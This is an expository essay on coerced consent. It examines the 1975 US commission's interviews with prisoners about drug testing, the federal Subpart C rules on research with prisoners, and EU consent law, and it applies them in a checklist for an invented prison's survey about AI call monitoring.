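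| Tracked job | Depends on the other jobs available | Usually not coercive | Not coercive, unless employers suppress better jobs |
| Room sensors | Coercive if there is no other care | Depends on the right to care and privacy | Usually not coercive |

A deployer shouldn't decide whether an offer is coercive by counting how many philosophers take each side. Blame for people's lack of alternatives doesn't settle whether a system is harmful or justified. A scan that determines whether a family gets food can harm them even if the agency had no part in the war that left them dependent on aid. Similarly, a prison may be partly to blame for the lack of other phone lines and still be justified in monitoring calls.

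When theories disagree, the best response is usually to provide another way of getting the same thing. An aid agency could accept a card and a photograph from people who decline the scan. A care home could offer a call button and more frequent visits from staff, and an employer could judge work by its results. People then lose little by refusing, so these organizations no longer need to know which theory is correct. Employees may also be able to bargain collectively over the condition, but people in the other three cases seldom can.

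An alternative may defeat the purpose of the system. People who want to claim aid twice will choose the card, and prisoners planning crimes will choose the private line. That is a good reason to put safeguards on the alternative, such as limiting the private line to numbers the prison has already checked. When no safeguard is adequate, the deployer has to defend the condition on its merits and limit its uses to those the defence supports.

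Offering an alternative, where possible, also improves the evidence. If the example prison had both a monitored line and a private one, prisoners who dislike monitoring would use the private line more often, while those who don't mind it would use both equally. Managers could learn about prisoners' preferences from this difference, provided that officers did not start searching the cells of everyone who chose the private line.

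## What happened when a US commission asked prisoners about research in 1975

On November 14, 1975, members of a federal commission visited the State Prison of Southern Michigan at Jackson and asked prisoners whether drug companies should stop testing new drugs there. Every prisoner they interviewed said no. The commission then recommended ending such testing in any prison that could not meet a long list of conditions. It published the prisoners' answers along with its reasons for overruling them.

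Paid drug testing gave prisoners an extra option in a place where they had few, and philosophers disagree about offers of this kind. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects explained in *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976) that American prisoners seldom took part in such research before 1940. During the Second World War, many volunteered for studies of diseases that afflicted the armed forces. After Congress tightened the rules on drug safety in 1962, companies relied on prisons for phase 1 trials, in which healthy people take a new drug for the first time so that researchers can learn how toxic it is and what dose is safe.

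By 1976, eight states and the Federal Bureau of Prisons had moved to abandon research in prisons. Congress had created the commission to write ethical guidelines for research on people and told it to examine whether prisoners could freely agree or refuse to take part.

### The visit to Jackson

Jackson was the largest penitentiary in the United States, with about 5,200 prisoners. Two drug companies, Parke-Davis and Upjohn, had constructed buildings on the grounds for phase 1 studies and shared a pool of about 800 volunteers. Prisoners received information about the research on arrival, and researchers contacted them again only if they asked. Volunteers needed a medical examination and the approval of the prison authorities. When a new study began, staff took names from the front of a card file and returned the names of those who declined. The prison did not note participation in a man's official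 record, so the parole board would not learn of it.

The commission's staff chose whom to interview from the master list of all prisoners. The 80 men who accepted an invitation and met the commissioners included both participants and nonparticipants in research. Commissioners saw them alone and in groups, and also met a group of men whom other prisoners had suggested. This procedure was better than many surveys of captive people because the interviewers did not run the prison and the warden did not pick the sample.

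Prisoners who took part said they valued the research, felt free to join or leave, and received enough information. They mentioned better living conditions, a good medical check and the wish to help others, but their main motive was clearly money. They generally rejected the suggestion that they were being coerced. Prisoners who did not take part had various reasons for staying out, but did not object to others taking part.

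The prisoners' strongest complaint about the research was that it paid too little, because the prison limited pay to the rates in its own industries. They also complained that men lost seniority in their prison jobs if they spent more than a week on an inpatient study, and that officials arbitrarily barred some prisoners from taking part. They objected to limits on taking part rather than pressure to do so, and directed most of their criticism at the prison itself.

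A sample consent form did not quite support what the men said about leaving, because it implied that participants could not withdraw whenever they wished. The companies' representatives called the wording a mistake and promised to correct it.

According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007), the leader of a group of prisoners told the visiting commissioners that random death was a way of life at Jackson and that the research unit was the only place where people didn't die. He asked them, "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?" The commission's own report does not mention this exchange. The Institute of Medicine took it from a 1989 article by Dubler and Sidel, so the wording may not be exact.

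### Who was in the research pool

After the visit, the commission's staff used the prison's daily roster to compare the 792 men in the pool on November 27 with a random sample of other prisoners. About 31 per cent of the pool was Black, compared with almost 68 per cent of the prisoners outside it. Men in the pool also tended to be older and had spent an average of almost two years in the prison, compared with one year for the others. An unusually high share lived in the two honor blocks, housing reserved for men with good conduct records.

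These figures count against the simplest version of the coercion charge, because the men in the worst conditions were not the most likely to volunteer. But they are consistent with the worry that volunteers had more to lose than other prisoners by displeasing the staff. Nobody could join without the authorities' approval, so a place in the pool may have been a privilege for men the prison trusted.

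The commission saw two ways to read the racial figures. If research was a burden, Black prisoners at Jackson carried less than their share. But the participants thought the benefits outweighed the burdens, and if they were right, white prisoners were getting more than their share of a benefit. The commission also had no evidence on whether one race took part in more of the riskier studies.

### The veto at Vacaville

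Some of the commissioners also visited the California Medical Facility at Vacaville, which held about 1,400 prisoners. An inmates' council there reviewed every research project and could veto any of them. At Jackson, the reviewers were five doctors, two lawyers and another lay member, and the state's director of corrections also had to approve each study.

A prisoner at Jackson who thought a study was wrong could refuse to join it, but the researchers would then take the next card from the file. The council at Vacaville could stop a study entirely. If it let a study proceed, that was some evidence that prisoners found the study acceptable, provided the council represented them and felt able to refuse. The commission did not report how prisoners chose the council or whether it had ever used its veto.

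Individual prisoners at Vacaville could also leave a study, and the records showed that many did. But they knew that if they left often, they would be less likely to be invited to later studies.

Two other visits help show how openly prisoners spoke to the commissioners. At Marquette, in Michigan, prisoners had to earn privileges with tokens for good behaviour, and they told the commissioners that the programme was "just another lock-up". At least some prisoners were therefore willing to criticize a programme they disliked, which makes fear a less likely explanation for the answers at Jackson. The answers at Walla Walla, in Washington State, deserve more caution. A unit there for difficult prisoners kept each new arrival in an isolation cell until he agreed to follow its rules, yet the men in the unit only praised it. They depended on it for their safety, because their reputation as informers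 made it dangerous for them to return to the ordinary prison.

### The case against research in prisons

In January 1976 the commission heard from people who mostly disagreed with the Jackson prisoners. More than 200 representatives attended the National Minority Conference on Human Experimentation, which the commission had arranged. The philosopher Joyce Mitchell Cook argued that people truly volunteer only when they are devoted to the purpose they serve, so prisoners who take part for other reasons are not true volunteers. That test seems too strict, since it would disqualify most people who work for pay. Another speaker, Alex Swan, held that prison is too coercive for consent to be voluntary. The law professor Larry Palmer saw little justification for a complete ban and wanted public scrutiny of each study instead.

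One workshop at the conference called for a moratorium on biomedical research that offered participants no treatment. Another wanted to ban biomedical research in prisons altogether.

At a public hearing on January 9, Matthew Myers of the American Civil Liberties Union's National Prison Project said prisoners might believe that taking part in research would help them get out early, whatever the official parole policy. The Jackson prisoners had said they knew it would not, but his point could still apply in other prisons. Joseph Stetler, president of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, said that to the best of his knowledge no prisoner had died or been permanently injured in research sponsored by drug companies.

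Allan Lawson of the Prisoners' Rights Council of Pennsylvania agreed with the critics that poverty, forced idleness and inhuman conditions made truly voluntary consent impossible. He also said that research gave prison administrators an excuse to neglect housing, medical care and jobs. But his council would still have allowed some research, with safeguards, until prisoners had other ways to earn money.

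### The survey of five prisons

The commission also hired the University of Michigan's Survey Research Center to study research at five prisons. In early 1976, its interviewers spoke to investigators on 41 studies and to members of the prisons' review committees. They also interviewed 181 prisoners who had taken part in research at four of the prisons and, at two of them, 45 who had never taken part or had not done so recently.

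The participants gave much the same answers as those at Jackson. Practically all said they had taken part voluntarily and had understood the information they received, and about 90 per cent said they would do it again. The 45 prisoners who had not taken part were less favourable on average and disagreed among themselves. Some strongly opposed research in prisons, and some suggested abolishing it. Their reasons for not taking part included fear of serious harm and mistrust of researchers, although others said nobody had asked them or they would join for a larger benefit.

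A sample of 45 people is too small to show how common opposition was, but it shows that the unanimity at Jackson did not extend to prisoners everywhere.

The survey also gave reasons to doubt how well participants understood the risks. Many consent forms were hard to read, and the forms for studies that investigators considered riskier tended to be harder. Researchers also always explained the studies aloud, which may have made up for the forms. But a prisoner who says he understood an explanation may still have missed something important. A vaccine research centre in Baltimore required its volunteers, who were not prisoners and were mainly students, to pass an examination on the study before it exposed them to any virus.

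### Why the commission recommended restriction

The commission based its reasoning on two principles, respect for persons and justice. It concluded that "the appropriate expression of respect consists in protection from exploitation". It argued that if people regularly do things they would avoid if they were stronger or better off, respecting them means protecting them from whatever seems to be compelling their choices. The commission preferred this reading to another it considered, that respect seems to require letting prisoners make any choice the law has not taken from them, including the choice to volunteer for research.

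The commission returned to this problem in the Belmont Report, its general statement of ethical principles. According to the Institute of Medicine, the report's principle of respect for persons means both treating people as autonomous and protecting those whose autonomy is diminished. The Belmont Report uses prisoners to show how these demands can conflict. Refusing to let prisoners volunteer seems disrespectful, but prison may subtly coerce them into research they would otherwise turn down.

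The argument from justice applied whether or not a particular prisoner had chosen freely. The commission was concerned that a deprived and easily available population allowed researchers to carry out studies that better-off people would refuse. It said that protecting prisoners from the risks of research was not its main aim, and that those risks might be rather small compared with those of other jobs. Prison authorities or powerful prisoners could also manipulate who took part, and the social classes from which many prisoners came seldom received the full benefit of medical advances.

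The commission also found little evidence that researchers needed to use prisoners. Other countries developed drugs without testing them in prisons, and some American centres already recruited volunteers who were not in prison. The commission did not consider convenience a good enough reason to use prisoners.

The commission therefore divided research into categories. It would allow low-risk studies of prisons and imprisonment even where conditions were bad, because researchers might need to study those conditions. It would also allow research on treatments likely to benefit the prisoners who took part. For anything else, including phase 1 trials, researchers would have to show that the work was important, that they had compelling reasons to involve prisoners, that the arrangement was fair, and that the prison offered a high degree of voluntariness and openness. Some commissioners opposed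 this last kind altogether but agreed to allow it on these terms. Existing projects without certification would have to end within a year.

To meet the requirement of voluntariness and openness, a prison had to allow prisoners uncensored communication with outsiders and maintain a grievance committee that included elected prisoners. Parole boards could not take participation in research into account. The prison also had to meet 17 standards for living conditions, including no overcrowding, single cells for those who wanted them, working toilets, good medical care, and other work that paid about as much as research. Prisoners had to be able to lock their own cells where security allowed.

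These standards can be read as a response to the prisoner at Jackson. If the research unit is the only safe place in a prison, a man may volunteer to escape the cell blocks, and his decision is weak evidence of what he thinks of the research. By requiring decent conditions before anyone offered prisoners a place in a study, the commission was trying to give them a better alternative to volunteering.

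Pay was harder to resolve, because the commission wanted to avoid both undue influence and exploitation. The prisoners had reason to complain about the rates. At a hospital research unit in Indianapolis, the drug company Eli Lilly paid free volunteers $7 a day and prisoners $3, the most their prison allowed.

One suggestion was that companies pay the same rate as they would outside prison. Participants would receive the usual prison wage, and the difference would go into a fund for all prisoners, which prisoners would help manage. The ethicist Roy Branson, who wrote a paper for the commission, thought pay was an insurmountable practical obstacle because the committee running such a fund could itself manipulate and coerce prisoners.

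### What the unanimous answer could prove

The Jackson interviews are good evidence that the men who attended preferred keeping the research to losing it, given the prison conditions at the time. Outsiders asked the question, the men freely criticized other things, and those who earned nothing from the research gave the same answer as those who earned something.

The interviews are weaker evidence about the men who did not attend. The fictional prison, which has 1,000 prisoners, shows why. If its managers drew 80 names at random, and all 80 prisoners came and honestly supported a proposal, the managers could be fairly confident that less than 4 per cent of prisoners opposed it. This is because if 36 of the 1,000 were opposed, a random group of 80 would include at least one opponent about 95 per cent of the time.

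Now suppose the managers had to invite 160 prisoners to get 80 interviews. If the other 80 declined because they opposed the proposal, only half of those invited would support it, but the interviews would not show this. The commission did not report how many men at Jackson declined its invitation.

The prisoners' answers also could not show that participation was voluntary in the sense that mattered to the commission. A man can truthfully say that nobody forced him to volunteer even if his only alternative is having no money. The commissioners reported what the prisoners thought about ending the research, but not whether they would still have volunteered if an ordinary prison job had paid as much and the cell blocks had been as safe as the research unit. That information would have tested the commission's suspicion that prisoners would not have taken part in better circumstances.

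Some of the commission's evidence counted against that suspicion. John Arnold, who had spent 29 years testing drugs in prisons, had opened a centre in Kansas City for volunteers who were not in prison. About 60 per cent of his latest 150 subjects were former prisoners who chose to take part in research after their release. However, 90 per cent of the 150 were recently or seasonally unemployed, so many of them might have preferred a steady job.

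### Whether overruling the prisoners was paternalistic

Stetler argued that excluding prisoners from research would take away "another right of choice". This is an objection to paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Branson quotes Stetler in the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Appendix to Report and Recommendations* (1976), and also cites a federal appeals court's view that prisoners keep the rights of ordinary citizens except those that the law takes away expressly or by necessary implication.

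The commission's argument from respect was paternalistic. It set aside what competent adults said they wanted because it believed they would choose differently in better circumstances. It did not claim that the prisoners lacked the capacity to decide. Overriding their stated wishes can be justified, but it requires good evidence of what they would choose in those better circumstances, and the commission had little.

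The commission's argument from justice was not paternalistic. The commission could object to a system that placed the burdens of drug testing on confined people, even if every one of them was willing, without believing that they misjudged their own interests. Similarly, a government may set a minimum wage to prevent employers from profiting from desperation, even though this stops some people from taking jobs they would accept.

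Even so, much of the burden of the decision would fall on the prisoners, who would lose income and access to a safer place. The commission acknowledged that it had neither the expertise nor the mandate to reform prisons. Its conditions might have encouraged prisons and drug companies to improve the cell blocks to continue the research, but the regulations that followed left out the list of living standards.

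The commission was right not to treat the prisoners' unanimous answer as decisive. It did not show what those who had stayed away thought, or whether the system was fair. But it was a strong reason to look for a way to protect prisoners without taking away their income. Lawson's proposal to allow some research until prisoners had other ways to earn money would have done more to meet their concerns.

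The commission required only that each review committee include prisoners or their advocates, whom the other members could outvote. It could have recommended a veto like the one at Vacaville, which would have helped prisoners who wanted to stop a study. The men at Jackson wanted the research to continue, so they would have needed a say in the decision to end it.

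## Conditions to meet before asking: the rules for research on prisoners

In November 1978 the US government turned much of the commission's advice into regulations, which became Subpart C of 45 CFR 46, the federal rules on research with human subjects. Before inviting any prisoner to take part in a study, a researcher must satisfy an institutional review board, a committee that approves or rejects studies on people. The US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS, enforces Subpart C, which applies only to biomedical and behavioral research that the department conducts or supports.

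The extra rules exist because, according to their purpose clause, imprisonment may affect people's ability to make "a truly voluntary and uncoerced decision" about taking part. The drafters listed conditions that the study and the prison must meet first, because they did not think a signed form was enough to establish consent. They did not conclude that prisoners can never consent. A deployer that wants prisoners' views on an AI system faces several of the same dangers, so the list is a good place to start.

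### Who counts as a prisoner

Under Subpart C, a prisoner is anyone held involuntarily in a penal institution. This includes people awaiting trial, who may have even more reason to please the authorities than people serving a sentence. It also includes people held in a locked treatment centre as an alternative to prosecution or prison.

According to HHS's FAQ, parolees living at home are not prisoners, and people wearing monitoring devices generally are not. Nor are patients whom a court has committed to an ordinary psychiatric hospital because their illness makes them dangerous. Those patients cannot leave, so the definition of a prisoner does not closely match people's ability to refuse. It also excludes refugees, employees and most care-home residents.

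Some people enter a study while free and go to jail before it ends. They consented, but whoever wrote the consent form probably didn't have prison in mind. HHS guidance from 2003 requires the researcher to tell the board at once, and to stop all contact and data collection until the board has reviewed the study again. The board's chair can let the person continue in the meantime if leaving would be bad for them.

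### Who sits on the board

At least one board member must be a prisoner or a suitable representative of prisoners. Without one, a board of outside academics might not realize that, say, a prisoner who attends an afternoon interview misses his only chance to phone home. A majority of the non-prisoner members must have no association with the prison apart from serving on the board. Otherwise, a board of prison employees might approve whatever the warden wanted.

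HHS recommends choosing a representative who understands prison conditions from the prisoner's perspective. The board must have the required members every time it considers the study, including when the researcher proposes changes. Otherwise a researcher could get the study approved by a board with those members, then take contentious changes to a more lenient board without them.

As under the commission's plan, the other members can still outvote the prisoner.

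### Which studies the rules allow

Subpart C prohibits all research on prisoners except for a short list of categories:

- studies of the causes, effects and processes of imprisonment, and of criminal behaviour
- studies of prisons as institutions, or of prisoners as imprisoned people
- research on conditions that particularly affect prisoners as a class, such as hepatitis or drug addiction
- research on practices that aim to improve the health or well-being of the prisoners taking part, and have a reasonable chance of doing so

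Studies of imprisonment and of prisons may involve no more than minimal risk and inconvenience. Before approving research on conditions that affect prisoners as a class, HHS must consult experts and publish a notice that it intends to approve the study. It must do the same when a study of a promising treatment puts some prisoners in a control group that may not benefit. In 2003 HHS added a narrow fifth category for epidemiology.

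The categories are meant to stop researchers from using prisoners for convenience. A first safety trial of a blood-pressure drug in healthy prisoners, the kind of study done at Jackson, fits none of the categories.

The definition of minimal risk compares a study's risks with the harms that healthy persons normally meet in daily life or in routine examinations. HHS interprets "healthy persons" as people who are not prisoners. Otherwise, a board could use daily life in a violent prison as the baseline and classify a fairly dangerous study as minimal risk. The Institute of Medicine later proposed adding the words "living outside the correctional setting" to the definition to remove any doubt.

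### What the board must find

Even if a study fits a category, the board has to make six further findings before it can approve it.

The board must find that the advantages of taking part are not so great that they impair a prisoner's ability to weigh the risks. It compares them with the prison's ordinary living conditions, medical care, food, amenities and chances to earn money. Awkwardly, this rule against undue influence means that the worse the prison, the less a researcher may offer, because a small comfort means more to someone who has little.

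A board can also get this judgement wrong. In *Human Subjects Research with Prisoners*, Obasogie and Reiter cite newspaper reports about an HIV treatment trial that the University of Miami ran with prisoners in the late 1990s. The participants got better health care than other prisoners, more comfortable clothes and air-conditioned housing. They did not understand what a placebo was. This was one of the few prison studies that the federal rules covered.

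Some prison services avoid the problem by banning rewards. Silva, Matheson and Lavery (2017) report in *Ethics of health research with prisoners in Canada* that Canada's federal prison service allows no incentives for research participants, although policies vary across the country. Matheson and other colleagues had argued earlier that a ban may discriminate against prisoners, since people outside prison get paid for the same studies. Their objection is fair, since a ban prevents undue influence but allows some exploitation.

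The board must also find that volunteers outside prison would accept the risks. This protects prisoners from being recruited for studies that only they are desperate enough to join. A board can check this requirement by looking at who volunteers for similar studies elsewhere.

Selection must be fair to all prisoners, and neither the authorities nor other prisoners may interfere with it arbitrarily. Researchers must normally choose control subjects at random from the prisoners who qualify. Otherwise a place in a study could become a reward for good behaviour, as it may have been at Jackson.

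Researchers must present the information in language that prisoners understand. The Institute of Medicine thought researchers should also discuss how the results could affect a prisoner's life in prison. For example, a positive test for an infectious disease might affect his housing, work and family visits.

The parole clause requires adequate assurance that parole boards will ignore participation in research, and researchers must tell each prisoner so in advance. The assurance alone would not be enough because, as Matthew Myers warned the commission, prisoners may expect early release whatever the official policy. Even when a review board waives consent, researchers must give this notice wherever it is relevant.

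Finally, if participants may need examinations or care after the study, researchers must arrange them to allow for different sentence lengths, so that prisoners released partway through do not lose their treatment.

The institution then certifies to HHS that the board has made its findings, and HHS decides whether the study fits a category. HHS generally replies within a week, according to its newsletter for July and August 2026.

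These rules have barely changed since 1978. The latest amendments, in HHS's *Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects* (2024), made six changes to Subpart C, all technical. They match the text to a revision of the general rules that took effect in 2018 and 2019. Under that revision, some low-risk studies of the wider population can go ahead without full review even if a few participants happen to be prisoners. HHS's older online answers, which are marked as predating the change, still say that no exemptions apply. The 2026 newsletter restates the existing requirements and adds none.

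### What the rules cost

In 1989 Dubler and Sidel wrote that the regulations had led, as intended, to "the virtual elimination of biomedical research activity in prisons and jails". The Institute of Medicine quotes them and cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of American institutions doing clinical research in the late 1990s included prisoners. It also reports that in 1997, eight of New York State's estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV were in clinical trials.

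Eight out of 9,456 is about 0.08 per cent, or one prisoner in 1,182. The Institute of Medicine gives the figure as "less than 0.001 percent", apparently because someone added a percent sign to the fraction 0.0008 without multiplying it by 100.

By then, HIV trials offered some patients drugs they could not get otherwise, and AIDS activists outside prison had campaigned to get into them. A rule meant to spare prisoners the burdens of research may therefore have kept sick people from a benefit. The New York figure does not show how much of this exclusion was due to Subpart C, because it leaves out the share of free patients who were in trials and the number of prisoners who were eligible. State law was also a factor, since one survey found that 22 states banned all biomedical research on prisoners.

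Obasogie and Reiter dispute that the rules severely curtailed experiments on prisoners. They describe a company that contracted with authorities in at least five states between 2006 and 2008 to treat people facing drug charges with a combination of three drugs. The US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any of the three for addiction. The company charged $15,000 a person, and the programme was outside the federal research rules.

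Both accounts can be true, because Subpart C probably suppressed the research it covered while other research continued outside it. In 2007, the Institute of Medicine found that only three of the 17 federal agencies that had signed up to the general research rules followed Subpart C, and that private sponsors did not have to. It concluded that most research on prisoners took place outside Subpart C, much of it without review by any board.

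### The proposal to weigh risks and benefits

HHS had commissioned the Institute of Medicine's report to help it update the rules. The committee's main proposal was to abolish the categories and have boards weigh each study's risks and benefits. It argued that people could interpret the categories in different ways, and that a board applying them could reject a good study or pass a bad one without looking closely at how the study would affect prisoners.

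The committee wanted to limit boards' discretion in weighing risks and benefits. Biomedical studies would need some existing evidence that the treatment was safe and effective, which would rule out early trials. At least half of the participants would have to be people outside prison, so that researchers could not rely on prisoners for convenience. A national panel would have to consider a study in public before it could exceed the limit on prisoners or go ahead without an established benefit. Boards could count only benefits to the participants themselves in biomedical trials, but in low-risk social research they could also count benefits to prisoners as a class.

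The committee also wanted the rules to cover everyone whose liberty the criminal justice system restricts. In 2004 that was nearly 7 million people, including 4.9 million on probation or parole. It wanted each study to have an advocate who knew the prison but did not work for it, and it wanted Congress to apply the same rules whoever paid for the research.

Obasogie and Reiter think the proposal is too permissive. The commission recommended restrictions because of prison conditions, and Obasogie and Reiter argue that overcrowding, violence and medical care have since become worse. They also criticize the committee for visiting only one prison and one prison medical facility, although it did consult a panel that included former prisoners. In their view, a prisoner who joins a trial because the prison doctor is useless needs a better doctor, and offering him the trial may be coercive.

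Whether the proposal would be looser depends on who funds the research. It would allow some HHS-funded trials that fit none of Subpart C's categories. But a drug company that can currently ignore Subpart C would face an independent board, a limit on the number of prisoners and an on-site advocate.

Chwang makes the opposite objection in *Against Risk-Benefit Review of Prisoner Research*. The committee modelled its proposal on the rules for children, who need others to judge their interests for them, but most prisoners are competent adults. If the worry is coercion, Chwang argues, the remedy is to prevent it, because a good ratio of benefit to risk does not make coercion acceptable. The general rules already require the risks of every study to be reasonable, and he sees no reason to think that boards apply that test less accurately to prisoners.

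Chwang is right that a low risk cannot make bad consent valid, but extra limits on risk can still be worth having where bad consent is more common. Suppose 100 people in the invented prison join a study, 20 of them because they are afraid to refuse, while in a similar study outside only 2 in 100 are unwilling. If both studies carry a 1 per cent chance of serious injury, the expected number of injuries to unwilling people is 0.2 in the prison and 0.02 outside. Cutting the permitted risk in the prison to 0.1 per cent would make the two equal. The 20 prisoners would still have a complaint, but they would be less likely to be seriously injured.

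Chwang's own argument shows why such mistakes are hard to rule out. He accepts that consent is invalid if a prisoner wrongly believes he will be punished for declining. He also notes that a frightened prisoner may tell regulators whatever will satisfy them, so no interview can prove that he isn't afraid. Chwang concludes that oversight should be closer. This difficulty is also a reason to limit the harm in case oversight fails.

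HHS has not adopted the proposal, and the categories remain in force.

### Consent under European law

European law deals with unequal power partly by limiting when an organization can rely on consent. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. Its recitals, the explanatory notes that guide interpretation, add that consent is not free if a person cannot refuse without detriment. They also advise against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, especially if the organization is a public authority.

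In 2019 Sweden's data protection authority applied this reasoning to a school in Skellefteå that had used facial recognition to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held that it was invalid because the pupils depended on the school. The authority fined the municipality 200,000 kronor.

Consent can be valid despite an imbalance of power. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gives the example of a film crew working in part of an office. Employees can validly agree to appear in the background if those who object get equivalent desks elsewhere and suffer no penalty.

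When consent is invalid, an organization may still be able to process the data on another legal basis, such as a public duty, but it must show that the processing is necessary. Prisons mostly work this way already. When a European prison handles data to carry out sentences or prevent crime, a separate directive on law enforcement applies instead of the GDPR. The directive requires the processing to be based in law and necessary for the prison's task, and it allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. These requirements apply even if the prisoner consents.

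The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires consent in one situation that resembles research, when many high-risk AI systems are tested in real-world conditions before they go on the market. Under Article 60, a regulator must approve the test plan, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's recommendations. The test may last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Under Article 61, participants must freely consent beforehand. The tester must explain the test's purpose and duration, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and the right to refuse or leave without giving a reason or suffering any detriment.

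The Act makes an exception for law enforcement. If asking for consent would prevent the test, the tester can go ahead without it, provided that the test and its outcome have no negative effect on the people involved and the tester deletes their personal data afterwards. The Act defines law enforcement to include carrying out criminal penalties, so a prison could try to use the exception to test call-monitoring software. It might argue that prisoners who were planning crimes would refuse consent, leaving the software with nothing to detect. But the prison could not then search a prisoner's cell because of an alert from the test, since the search would be a negative effect.

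Article 60 also requires protection for people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, but it does not mention confinement. A healthy 30-year-old prisoner therefore gets no special protection under that clause, though he may find it harder to refuse than a pensioner living at home.

### A checklist for an AI deployment

A deployer can adapt Subpart C into checks to make before asking anyone's opinion. Suppose the managers of the invented prison plan to survey 100 of their 1,000 prisoners about call monitoring. They also want to test the software for three months on a wing that holds 250 people. Anyone who returns the survey will get $20 in phone credit, and a prison job pays $10 a week.

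| Check | The managers' first plan for the survey | What they should change |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover everyone who cannot safely refuse? | Sentenced prisoners only | Include people awaiting trial, and consult staff and families separately |
| Are the reviewers independent? | The deputy warden and the vendor approve it | Appoint an outside majority and a current or former prisoner |
| Is there a good reason to ask these people? | The vendor also wants the answers to improve products for other customers | Ask only what this prison needs to know |
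| Could the reward distort judgement? | Two weeks' wages for each completed form | Give everyone invited a small credit, whether or not they answer |
| Would free people accept the risk? | Named forms go to the security office | Keep names off the forms and send them to an outside body |
| Is selection fair? | Officers choose the 100 | Draw names at random from the full roll |
| Is the information clear? | One page of legal English | Explain every planned use of the recordings, in the languages prisoners speak |
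| Can answering or refusing affect parole or treatment inside? | Nobody has said | Bar any such use in writing, and tell prisoners beforehand |
| What happens afterwards? | Nothing | Publish the results, set a date for deleting the forms, and name an outside contact for complaints |

It helps to pay every prisoner who receives an invitation, whether or not they answer, so that they lose nothing by refusing. This costs more per answer but makes the answers more useful.

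With these changes, the survey could meet all the conditions, but the trial on the wing could not. The 250 prisoners there have no other phone, so they can decline the monitoring only by giving up their calls. The managers also cannot promise that taking part will have no effect on parole or discipline, because the software is meant to find things that staff will act on. Researchers can keep their files from the parole board and still do their research, but monitoring is useless unless someone receives the results.

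The managers could get closer by offering a second, unmonitored line, or by running the software silently and checking its alerts only after the trial. But in a silent trial nobody would see an alert about a suicide threat in time, and if staff watched for such alerts, the trial would no longer be silent. The managers would have to decide whether staff will watch for these alerts, and tell prisoners what they decided.

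So the managers can use the survey to learn what prisoners think of monitoring, but neither the survey nor the trial gives them prisoners' consent to being monitored.

### What does not carry over to deployment

The biggest difference is that deploying an AI system is usually not research. The federal rules, in the version that the Institute of Medicine reprints, define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Prisons install call monitoring to help run the prison. Even a survey of prisoners may count as ordinary management if the managers want the answers only for their own decision. The revised general rules also expressly exclude information that a criminal justice agency collects and analyses, with legal authority, solely for criminal justice purposes.

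As a result, no review board has to look at the system. A university researcher with HHS funding who wanted to interview 20 prisoners about their phone calls would normally need approval from a board that includes a prisoner or prisoner representative, as well as written authorization from HHS. The prison could record and analyse every call those 20 people made without asking any board.

Training an AI model on the recordings is a harder case. HHS counts research that uses identifiable private information about prisoners as research on them. But a company building a product for sale can argue that it is not seeking generalizable knowledge. It could also argue that the calls are not private information, because the definition covers behaviour that people reasonably expect nobody to record, and callers hear at the start of each call that it is recorded. In any case, Subpart C applies only to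 work that HHS conducts or supports.

The same gap exists in Canada and the EU. Silva and colleagues found it unclear how much of Canadian prison services' internal research gets a formal ethics review. The EU AI Act's consent rule covers a system only while it is being tested in real-world conditions. A deployer that later uses the finished product has other duties under the Act, but it does not have to get the consent of everyone the product affects.

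Subpart C is also written on the assumption that a person who declines is no worse off. A prisoner who turns down a drug trial keeps the rights he had, but if he turns down monitoring he loses access to the phone. The rules don't fit the scale of a deployment either. A study has a list of participants and an end date, whereas monitoring covers every prisoner and everyone they call, and it can change with each software update. A deployer using the checklist would have to repeat it whenever the vendor added a new use, such as matching voices in old recordings.

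A prison can set up a board voluntarily. The managers of the invented prison could create one with an outside majority and two former prisoners, but they could also dissolve it if it turned them down. Researchers under Subpart C cannot do that, because HHS will not let their study begin without a board's approval.

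## Measuring how much pressure people feel

A review board can remove some sources of pressure on prisoners, but it cannot tell whether a particular prisoner still feels he has to agree. The obvious way to find out is to ask him. When researchers have asked prisoners, people under court supervision and psychiatric patients, most have said that nobody forced them to take part in a study.

These answers measure felt pressure, a person's sense that someone or something is pushing them towards a choice. This differs from being unable to refuse. A prisoner may feel no pressure because he wanted to say yes anyway, and never learn what would have happened if he had said no. Another may feel pressure because he fears a punishment that nobody planned.

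### Prisoners who joined clinical studies

Some of the most detailed results come from the psychiatrist Paul Christopher and his colleagues, who questioned American prisoners about taking part in six clinical studies. They published separate analyses of 70, 55 and 72 people, and these samples probably overlap.

In *Prisoner Participation in Psychiatric-related Research* (Christopher and Lidz, 2015), the 70 participants rated how much they agreed with statements about enrolling. None felt threatened into joining, one felt pressured, one felt that the study had taken advantage of them, and two felt exploited. All but one thought prisoners should have more access to research.

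*Using Prisoners as Research Subjects Raises Ethical Concerns* (Evans, 2017) describes longer interviews with the 55 prisoners. None said that anyone had coerced them, and 43 said specifically that nobody had. To Christopher's surprise, a sizeable minority had felt pressure not to join the study. Relatives, friends or other prisoners had discouraged 17 of them, and 16 had overheard officers criticizing the study. Six worried that prison medical staff would treat them worse for enrolling. Because all 55 had joined, the interviews could not show how many other prisoners the officers had discouraged from joining.

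A deployer should therefore look for pressure in both directions. Managers who have already chosen an AI system may push prisoners to approve of it, while officers who resent the extra work, or expect the software to watch them too, may discourage prisoners from answering at all.

Forty-six of the 55 prisoners interviewed said they enrolled because they had few alternatives or were dissatisfied with the prison's treatments. Keramet Reiter saw a risk of coercion in this, as she had in the Institute of Medicine's proposals. She pointed out that nearly a quarter had felt desperate, very scared or extremely worried about their illnesses. Christopher replied that coercion requires a threat to make someone worse off, and that the real danger was exploitation. Both accepted the prisoners' testimony but disagreed, as the philosophers do, about the baseline for judging coercion.

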